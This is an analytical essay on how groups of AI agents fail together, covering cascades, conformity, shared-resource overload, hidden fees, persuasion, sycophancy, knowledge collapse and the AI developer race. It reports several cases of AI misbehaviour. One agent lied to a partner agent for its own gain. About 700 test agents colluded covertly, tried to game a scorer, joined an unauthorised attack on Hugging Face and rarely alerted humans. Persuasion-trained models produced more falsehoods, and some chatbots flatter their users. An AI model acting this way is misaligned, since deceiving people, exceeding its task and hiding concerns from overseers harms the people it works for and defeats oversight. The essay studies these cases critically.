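Suppose again that ordinary traders have bid a share worth 100 dollars up to 130. Twenty AI agents estimate its value. Each is off by about 10 dollars, and their errors are unrelated. Nearly all of them think 130 is too high, so they sell. The average of their estimates is typically only about 2 dollars off.

Now suppose they have all learned the same faulty way to value such companies, and each values this one at about 125. They stop selling when the price falls to 125, so most of the mispricing remains. If the faulty method gives 140, they buy and make the mispricing worse. Each is trading on its honest estimate of value rather than riding the bubble, so paying them to report what they believe would not help.

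When agents make the same mistake, they all lose together, so the market selection Friedman described won't drive out the mistaken ones. Agents with the same estimate also have little reason to trade with each other, so the market gives little warning of the error, and an outsider may take the lack of trading as a sign of confidence.

A trader who didn't share the error could earn a great deal, and more so the more alike the other agents are, because nobody would be competing for the profit. But like any arbitrageur, the trader would have to hold out until the price recovered, with almost all the money in the market on the other side.

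## How groups of AI agents imitate one another and overload shared resources

AI models that share a blind spot can all be wrong without seeing each other's answers. Agents whose errors are unrelated can also all be wrong if they act one after another and each sensibly copies the ones before it.

### How sensible copying goes wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains imitation through *information cascades*, in which people stop acting on their own information because other people's choices outweigh it.

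Suppose people choose one at a time between two restaurants, A and B. Each person has a private tip about which is better, and each tip independently has a 70 percent chance of being right. They can see earlier choices but not the tips behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own tip.

1. The first person follows her tip, so everyone can work out what it was.
2. The second person does the same. If his tip disagrees with her choice, the evidence is tied and he follows his own, so his choice also reveals his tip.
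3. If the first two chose differently, their tips cancel out and the third person starts afresh. If both chose A, she chooses A even if her own tip favours B, because two tips against one still make A 70 percent likely to be better.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same evidence as she did and also copies, as does everyone after him.

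The cascade starts as soon as one of these pairs agrees. Both tips in a pair are right 49 percent of the time and wrong 9 percent of the time, and otherwise the process starts again. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155.

The group settles on the worse restaurant about 15.5 percent of the time, however large it is. If 101 people instead voted according to their own tips, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

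Someone who joins a cascade has good reason to copy the people ahead of her in the queue, because she will be wrong 15.5 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if she relied on her tip alone. But copying hurts the people behind her, who could have learned from her tip if she had acted on it.

Better information helps, but it matters who has it:

| Quality of the tips | How often the group settles on the wrong choice |
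|---|---|
| Everyone's tip is right 70% of the time | 15.5% |
| Everyone's tip is right 80% of the time | 5.9% |
| Everyone's tip is right 90% of the time | 1.2% |
| The first person's is right 75% of the time, everyone else's 70% | 25% |
| The first person's is right 90% of the time, everyone else's 70% | 10% |

Replacing the first person with a slightly better-informed one makes the group perform much worse. If the others know she is better informed, the second person copies her even when his own tip disagrees, and the whole group ends up relying on a single tip. The group therefore amplifies her errors, even though she acted honestly and nobody tried to exploit anyone. An expert who goes first improves the result only if she is right more than 84.5 percent of the time.

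*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) argues that overconfident people can help a group. If the third person overrates her tip and chooses B after two people have chosen A, she has only a 30 percent chance of being right, but her choice shows later people what her tip was. A few people like her can keep giving the group new information, though they are more likely to choose wrongly themselves. A group of agents that all weigh the evidence perfectly may therefore do worse than one with some stubborn members.

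### Conformity among AI agents

AI agents also follow majorities, sometimes with less reason to than the people in the restaurant queue. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents judge whether a news story was true. Some agents quickly gathered reports from popular outlets, others checked specialist sources more slowly, and a final agent read both and gave a verdict. Unlike the people in the queue, the final agent could read the evidence against the majority.

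Across experiments on group decisions, Huang and colleagues found that the majority's view tended to win over better-supported minority views. In repeated discussions, this happened even when the moderating agent had initially opposed the majority. They also found that when one agent appeared to have authority, later agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted its position.

Huang and colleagues warn that greater capability could make groups more prone to confident mistakes. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they varied how the agents interacted and kept the agents the same.

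An agent that defers to a better-informed one also has to trust it to be honest. In another of their experiments, one agent could see a map of valuable and dangerous squares, while a second agent had to rely on the first one's reports and could not check them. Both agents were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. The first agent misreported squares in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. Most often it swapped the values of good and fairly good squares, so that its partner took the fairly good ones and left the better ones for it.

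Agents can also develop shared preferences that none of them had to begin with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on one name, usually within about 15 rounds per agent.

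The groups strongly favoured some names, even where a single agent with no memory had no clear preference. Choosing between the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8 percent of the time in its first round, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third round it picked M 56 percent of the time and had begun to treat mirror-image histories differently. After two failed rounds with M and then Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time, but after Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Agents then met M more often and adopted it, which made M even more common.

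Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B gave up the less favoured name even without such agents. With Llama 3 70B, one such agent could convert the rest of a group of 48, while with Llama 2 70B it could take 67 percent of the group. In experiments with people, it took about 25 percent.

Neither name was better, so the experiment shows how agents coordinate rather than how they make mistakes. It resembles a Keynesian beauty contest in which all the faces are equally attractive, and agents are rewarded only for matching one another. But the result does mean that testing agents one at a time may not reveal how a group will behave. If one of the names had been a false belief, tests of single agents would not have revealed a problem.

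### Seven hundred agents join an attack

A much larger group of agents went wrong together in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them later took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

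Joining was almost universal among agents already in contact. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted to learn how the test was scored, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several reasons.)

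This was probably only partly imitation. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal model, and many had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly with the flaw they had to use. Agents that similar might have made the same choice without seeing what the others did. But the example of other agents clearly influenced some of them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside what it was supposed to do, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

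The agents were also mistaken about what they needed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper describing the test, and they concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so they could have submitted the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and the attack grew out of that effort.

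The group could correct other mistakes. When one agent announced that it could predict the next wave of system resets, the others soon showed that it was wrong, because they could all see when resets happened. But an agent that submitted its answers stopped running before it could learn how the scorer had treated them, so the belief about the scorer was much harder to disprove.

The agents also shared information, unlike people in a cascade, who keep it to themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. The mistaken belief survived anyway, so a willingness to share information doesn't guarantee that a group will correct itself.

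Some agents did object. One decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept taking part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The veto could stop the email because that agent had asked the group for consent first.

These were rare exceptions. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, which only other agents read. METR relied heavily on AI models to search more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it may have missed some objections.

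### When everyone avoids the crowd together

When agents compete for a charging point or a fast road, each does better by doing the opposite of what the others do. Their choices are strategic substitutes, which in the earlier example helped clever agents offset other people's mistakes. But those agents knew what everyone would do, including one another. Agents that only react to what happened last time may all react in the same way.

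The economist Brian Arthur (1994) described the problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 of them do.

Suppose everyone expects this week's crowd to be the same size as last week's. If 30 people went last week, all 100 expect plenty of room and go. The next week they all expect a crowd and stay home, and the week after that they all go again. A cleverer forecasting method doesn't help if they all use it. If it predicts a crowd of 60 or fewer, everyone goes, and if it predicts more, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong either way.

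Capable agents can fix this if there are few enough of them. Say 60 people use the simple rule and 40 can predict what those 60 will do. When the 60 go, the 40 stay home, and the bar is exactly full. Because the evening went well, the 60 go again the next week and the 40 stay home again, so the problem disappears. But with 50 of each, when the 50 simple-rule users go, there is room for only 10 of the predictors. If the predictors all reason identically, either all 50 of them go or none do.

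Flipping a coin works better than identical reasoning. If each of the 100 people goes with a probability of 60 percent, the crowd averages 60 and is typically off by about 5. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for what happens when decisions are correlated. If N people each go with probability p, and the correlation between any two people's decisions is ρ, the variance of the crowd is

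Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of only 0.1, the typical miss rises from 5 people to 16. Correlated errors among forecasters do the same damage, but here the correlation can arise without any agent believing something false, when agents respond to the same news in the same way.

A group can also fail because its agents all avoid the same work. Huang and colleagues gave three agents a three-step project that would fail unless each agent claimed a different step. When two of the steps offered little reward for the time they took, the agents waited for one another to take them, and all three runs failed.

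### Seven small models and one scarce resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) set up a small version of the bar problem with seven AI agents, which he compares to devices such as medical monitors sharing a wireless channel or electric cars sharing charging points. The agents ran on six very small language models (one of them used twice), with 124 to 410 million parameters each. The resource could serve one to six agents at a time, depending on the experiment.

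In each round, a model saw how many agents had asked for the resource recently and predicted the next number. A separate program added up the probability that the model gave to numbers within the capacity. Call this q. The agent then asked for the resource with probability

d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q),

where d is its "disposition". An agent with d at 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d at 0 does the opposite. If the model thinks there is an 80 percent chance of room, the first agent asks 80 percent of the time and the second asks 20 percent of the time.

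Johnson compared five versions of the group. In the simplest, each agent asked for the resource at random, with a probability that matched the capacity. If there was room for two of seven agents, each asked two sevenths of the time. The other versions added learning, different models, or both, and the most elaborate also let agents form "tribes" with others of similar disposition. Agents learned by adjusting d.

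The results depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. When this ratio was below about 0.5, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least, and identical models that learned did worst. When it was above about 0.6, groups of different models that learned hardly ever overloaded it. The crossover stayed near 0.5 in groups of 11 and 15. Tribes helped when the resource was scarce because they limited how many agents acted together. For example, seven agents split into two tribes of three and a loner can't overload the resource as badly as seven agents acting together.

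When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate group overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. The agents that followed their models' forecasts still had a "win rate" of 84.2 percent. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting while the system fails.

The scoring makes that description misleading. An agent won a point by getting the resource when there was room, or by holding back when there wasn't. The system had room in only 8.5 percent of rounds, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points came from agents that held back during an overload, having correctly predicted that they would get nothing. An agent that never asked would probably have won even more often.

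Several other features of the result come from the design. Johnson set the starting dispositions by hand, spacing them evenly from 0 to 1. When the models forecast a crush, the agents at the low end went against the forecast and asked for the resource, which explains much of the overload when there was room for only one. Johnson also added the tribes as a separate layer of code, so the models didn't form them unprompted. With room for one, coin-flippers overload the resource only about 26 percent of the time, but that is because the right rate was built into them, while the other agents didn't know the capacity or the size of the group.

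Even at high capacity, where the results were good, only about three or four of the agents in tribes asked for the resource. With space for five, they seldom overloaded it but usually left some of it unused. Coin-flippers trying to fill it would have overloaded it about 36 percent of the time. Whether the agents in tribes did better than coin-flippers depends on whether overload does more harm than waste, as it might on a hospital's wireless channel but probably not at a car park.

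Huang and colleagues describe a clearer case of agents profiting from scarcity. Three agents each needed ten hours on a computer, in two stages of six and four hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and the second agent never finished. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure because two agents monopolised the machine. The alliance was unfair to the second agent, but it did complete two jobs. No job would have been completed in the original order, because all three agents would have finished the first stage and none could have afforded the second.

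### Do larger models do worse?

None of Johnson's comparisons varies the models' intelligence. He uses "sophistication" to mean a mixture of diversity, learning and tribes. His title's claim that increasing intelligence can worsen collective outcomes therefore depends largely on the experiments he ran with Mori on commercial models.

In those experiments, four agents shared a resource with room for two. Unlike the tiny models, these agents were given the capacity and the number of players. Agents running on larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for agents running on smaller models from the same companies. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the rate would have been 31 percent.

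This is weak evidence that capability caused the difference. Mori and Johnson varied several things at once across 43 runs, including the agents' personalities, and they accept that this may have distorted the comparison between large and small models. Personality had a very large effect. In groups of three large-model agents with room for one, the overload rates were:

| Personality given to all three agents | Overload rate |
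|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Likes to do the opposite of others | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

A sentence or two of instructions changed the overload rate by 64 percentage points, more than three times the difference between large and small models. A few more optimistic agents in the large-model groups could have produced much of the difference between model sizes.

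By Mori and Johnson's own measure, the agents' choices within each group were almost uncorrelated, so these groups also don't fit the explanation that similar agents fail by making the same choices at the same time. The optimists overloaded the resource because each asked for it nearly all the time. They shared a mistake about how much capacity there was, and an agent could have corrected it by asking less often.

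The scoring also encouraged agents to ask. As in Johnson's experiment, an agent lost a point for holding back when there was room, just as it did for asking when too many others asked. If four agents share a resource with room for two and all ask with the same probability, none can score more by changing that probability when it is about 65 percent. They would then overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8 percent is therefore close to what selfish players would produce under this scoring. The larger models did worse, and the study doesn't establish why.

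People also struggle with this problem. Mori and Johnson cite experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players swung between extremes and rarely reached an equilibrium. They also cite Takata and colleagues, who put 20 AI agents in a version of the bar problem and let them talk to each other. Attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity, a much milder failure than in the groups of four.

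## Profiting from people's mistakes outside financial markets

Companies can profit when customers misjudge what they are buying, and so can the AI systems that write their advertisements or talk to their customers. By an argument like Friedman's, a rival should be able to win over a company's customers by pointing out their mistake.

### Why a rival may not expose a hidden fee

Gabaix and Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that the rival may have nothing to gain. In their example, a hotel room costs 100 dollars to supply. Guests don't think about parking, telephone calls or room service when they book, and each later pays 20 dollars for these extras, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to 80 dollars, so the hotel breaks even.

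Now an honest hotel opens. It charges 100 dollars, includes the extras and warns everyone about the fees elsewhere. Guests who hear the warning learn to avoid those fees, for example by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If they count the inconvenience as a 10-dollar loss, a night at the first hotel now costs them the equivalent of 90 dollars. They stay there, and the honest hotel gains no customers from its warning. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

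Informed guests pay less for the room than it costs the hotel to provide because uninformed guests pay the fee. Like traders who ride a bubble, informed guests profit from other people's mistake and have no reason to correct it.

Whether the hidden fee lasts depends on how many guests overlook it. A hotel can charge 20 dollars for the extras and sell them only to unaware guests, or charge 10 dollars and sell them to everyone, since informed guests will pay up to 10 dollars to avoid the inconvenience. The higher fee earns more if over half the guests are unaware. In general, hidden fees can persist if the unaware share of customers is larger than

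cost of avoiding the fee / largest fee a firm can charge.

In a fully competitive market, the model gives these prices:

| Guests unaware of the fee | Room | Fee | Cost to an unaware guest | Cost to an informed guest, including inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20 | $100 | – |
| 75% | $85 | $20 | $105 | $95 |
| 55% | $89 | $20 | $109 | $99 |
| 25% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

As more guests become informed, the unaware guests at first pay more, because fewer of them are left to subsidise the room. More guests also take the trouble to avoid extras that cost nothing to provide. Once fewer than half are unaware, hotels advertise the fee and everyone pays 100 dollars.

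The result also fails if all customers are alert, because they assume a hidden price is high, so firms do better to reveal it. It can also fail if customers learn from experience. Suppose each guest stays at a hotel ten times, overlooks a 20-dollar fee on the first two visits, and avoids it afterward. The hotel then earns 40 dollars per guest from the fee. It would earn 100 dollars per guest from a 10-dollar fee that everyone is willing to pay, so it prefers the lower fee even if all its guests start out unaware.

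Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. In one survey they cite, only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although over the printer's life the ink costs ten times as much as the machine.

### When most customers have a clever assistant

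The hotel's rival can't make money by exposing the hidden fee because it has only hotel rooms to sell. An AI assistant that customers pay to read the small print could, and if everybody used one, hidden fees would disappear.

Assistants could have the opposite effect if only some guests use them, because they also make fees easier to avoid. Suppose 80 percent of guests already know about the fees, which is enough to keep prices transparent, so everyone pays 100 dollars. If those guests then get assistants that cut the inconvenience of avoiding the fee from 10 dollars to 2, hotels can no longer sell them the extras for 10 dollars, and a 20-dollar fee aimed at the other 20 percent becomes more profitable. The room price falls to 96 dollars, guests with assistants pay 98 dollars including the inconvenience, and everyone else pays 116. The assistants have brought back the exploitation of uninformed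 guests, even though each one serves its owner honestly.

### Competing for an audience

In the hotel example, the firms' only skill is knowing what customers overlook. AI models can learn by trial and error what persuades an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The model learned from the version most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions.

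El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained self, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods. The second method gave these results:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
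| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts. Some falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

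The study's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. The election figures in the summary come from two different models. The social media figures come from the same model and training method. Qwen's posts won 7.5 percentage points more often than they would in an even contest, and its rate of disinformation nearly tripled.

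Lying also explains little of the success in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by almost 6. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The models seem to have learned mostly legitimate persuasion, along with some dishonesty.

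They could do so because the audience saw only the messages and had no way to check them. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and buy elsewhere next time. But real people did share the simulated audience's taste, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), almost exactly the simulated rate.

The experiment shows what happens when models get better at predicting an audience and nothing rewards them for being right. It doesn't show that larger models would lie more, since both models were about the same size. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so popularity and disinformation don't have to rise together.

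### Chatbots that flatter

A chatbot can win over its users by telling each one what they want to hear. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. The chatbot agrees with users, flatters them and avoids criticism even when criticism would help them more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that language models may abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, and that sycophantic help can mislead people who are trying to solve a problem.

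*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering responses harmed people's judgment, yet participants rated them higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

People may still prefer a flattering chatbot after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the flattering chatbot 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

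Other evidence points the opposite way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a version made more sycophantic, and participants, if anything, liked the sycophantic version less. Without knowing which model was which, they also chose OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a future task 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o. The study concludes that current models are not sycophantic enough to polarize people's choices and aren't moving toward that in the short run.

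These findings are compatible if people like flattery up to a point and dislike it beyond that. One experiment compared a flattering chatbot with neutral and challenging ones, while the other added flattery to a commercial model whose maker may already have adjusted it to users' taste. Competition would then push chatbots toward the amount of flattery users enjoy, which may still be more than is good for their judgment.

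An honest chatbot has better prospects than the honest hotel. Informed hotel guests don't switch because somebody else is subsidising their room, but nobody subsidises a flattered user, who can leave once she prefers the truth. In the experiment with three chatbots, 45 percent of participants chose one that didn't flatter them. Many of the rest seem to have wanted to feel understood, and warning them that the flattering chatbot gives poor advice might not change their minds. These experiments measured preferences after brief use, so they don't show which chatbot people would still use after a year, once some bad advice had harmed them.

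### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Talking with an AI can also make people less mistaken. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchange three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. When the model argued against the theory, belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

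Members of the same team later found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In another follow-up, the model's success depended on its use of facts and evidence. This is close to the optimistic view of capable participants, since the model has more information than the other person, can answer their particular reasons, and changes their mind by being right.

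But persuasive models can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, from early 2026, Costello and other researchers told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at raising belief as lowering it, and participants rated the version that promoted the conspiracy more favorably. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

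The experimenters decided which side the model would argue, and participants didn't have to choose that model over a chatbot that agreed with them. A company that depends on its users' approval has a reason to make its model agree with them. These experiments show that AI models can correct false beliefs, but not that competition for users will lead companies to offer models that do.

### Accurate advice that leaves less to share

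An honest, accurate and popular AI adviser could still leave its users collectively worse informed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which good decisions require both general and personal knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much financial risk she can take. In the model, the personal knowledge is useless to her without the general knowledge.

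People learn about their own situation and about the subject in general at the same time. Someone who works through an investment decision learns about her own finances and adds a little to what everyone knows about investing, perhaps by posting an answer online. She makes the effort for her own benefit and doesn't consider what other people gain.

The AI in the model gives accurate advice about each person's own case, so people put less effort into learning. That is sensible for each of them, but they also add less to general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of what the community knows. In simplified form, it changes from one generation to the next as follows:

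next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + effort)),

where Σ² measures how fast old knowledge goes out of date. When X falls, knowing one's own case becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

Solving the model with made-up numbers shows how good advice can eventually do harm. Here a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both general matters and her own case:

| AI advice | Right about one's own case | Right about general matters in the long run | Successful decisions at first | Successful decisions in the long run |
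|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72% | 51% | 51% |
| Fairly accurate | 85% | 61% | 61% | 52% |
| Very accurate | 95% | 44% | 68% | 42% |

(The cost of effort is half its square, Σ² is 0.1 and every other constant is 1.)

Very accurate advice at first raises the success rate from 51 to 68 percent. As general knowledge decays, the rate falls to 42 percent, lower than without AI. Fairly accurate advice leads to a slightly higher success rate in the long run than no advice. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that people's welfare is often highest when the advice is fairly accurate rather than very accurate.

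In the model, general knowledge disappears altogether only if the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards. Roughly, people would have to cut their effort by more than 15/16 when the benefit of a little more effort halves. Few people are likely to give up learning that readily, so a partial loss of knowledge is more plausible than a complete one.

As in an information cascade, everyone chooses sensibly and nobody deceives or exploits anyone. The harm comes from accurate AI, so making the AI more honest wouldn't help.

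The conclusion depends on the AI's limits. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge and doesn't help people share it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing always raises welfare, and that if AI can generate some new knowledge by itself, some general knowledge survives even in the worst case. An AI that could fully replace human discovery would remove the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite studies finding that activity fell on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI, and that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. These findings support the first step of the argument, that people contribute less, but not the last, that their decisions eventually get worse.

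### The race among AI developers

Some critics see a similar pattern among AI companies, because firms that call the race to build more powerful systems dangerous are taking part in it. The clearest case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company's stock market filing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

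On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's main charges, which are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

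Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's participation differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. If many companies can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal how each does it. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports the company's warning that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. In September, after a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

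The developers' choices look like strategic complements, since each has more reason to hurry when its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI, and refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does.

Riding a bubble means joining for profit and planning to get out in time. Anthropic says it takes part in AI development to make the outcome safer, and a developer can't escape a catastrophe that harms everyone. The parallel works better for investors in AI companies, who can sell their shares before trouble comes, and for smaller harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

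A firm could also amplify the danger without riding, by making the race faster or less careful. As with traders, whether it does depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic's researchers, money and customers would otherwise have gone to less careful companies, Anthropic makes the race safer, though perhaps by less than it hopes. If much of that talent and money would have stayed out of the race, or if its models pushed rivals to release theirs sooner, it may have made things worse. Nobody can test this directly, because the race can't be rerun without Anthropic.

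Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally doesn't reveal its motives either. A firm that wanted a slower race might refuse because it expected others to take its place, and a firm that cared only about profit would refuse too. Limits that bind every developer would slow the race but reduce profits, so the first firm should support them and the second should oppose them.

The evidence on that is mixed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include outside testing and a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that other major developers backed his earlier call to slow down. But developers risk little by supporting a proposal until it is close to becoming law, and the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken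 safety bills at that stage. The comparison with riders would be much weaker if developers accepted burdensome limits once their rivals had to obey them too, and much harder to dismiss if they resisted such limits while continuing to warn of the danger.

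## Incentives and rules that make correction pay

Riders, makers of flattering chatbots, and hotels with hidden fees all earn more from a mistake than from correcting it. One remedy is to make correcting mistakes more profitable than leaving them uncorrected.

### Paying for the truth

Suppose an AI agent thinks an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. The crowd's forecast is 90 percent and will be the same tomorrow. The agent's employer could reward it for predicting the event accurately, for predicting tomorrow's crowd forecast, or for pleasing a customer who feels sure it will happen.

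To reward the first, the employer can use the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a low score is good. If the agent reports a probability r, it expects a score of

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is bad luck that no report can avoid. The rest is zero only if the agent reports its real belief.

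| Agent's report | Expected penalty if the outcome decides its pay | Penalty if tomorrow's crowd forecast decides its pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0 |

With the same knowledge, the agent reports 70 percent under one contract and 90 percent under the other. If its pay depends equally on both, its best report is 80 percent, which only weakly corrects the error. If it has to please the customer, it will report whatever the customer already thinks.

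*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) reviews several "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting honestly. These rules also give forecasters a reason to look for new information.

A prize for the best score can discourage honest reporting. Suppose ten agents all believe an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and only the one with the lowest Brier score wins anything. If nine of them report 70 percent, the tenth can report 100 percent and have, by its own estimate, a 70 percent chance of winning the whole prize. If it honestly reported 70 percent, all ten would tie and it would get a tenth of the prize.

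Brier scores also reward copying. An agent that repeats the market price will usually score well, and it corrects nothing.

### A market with a patron

Hanson's solution is to keep one public forecast that anybody can change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, so copying earns nothing and making the forecast worse loses money on average. In the version he favours, the payment is

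b × ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that actually happens, and b sets the size of the stakes.

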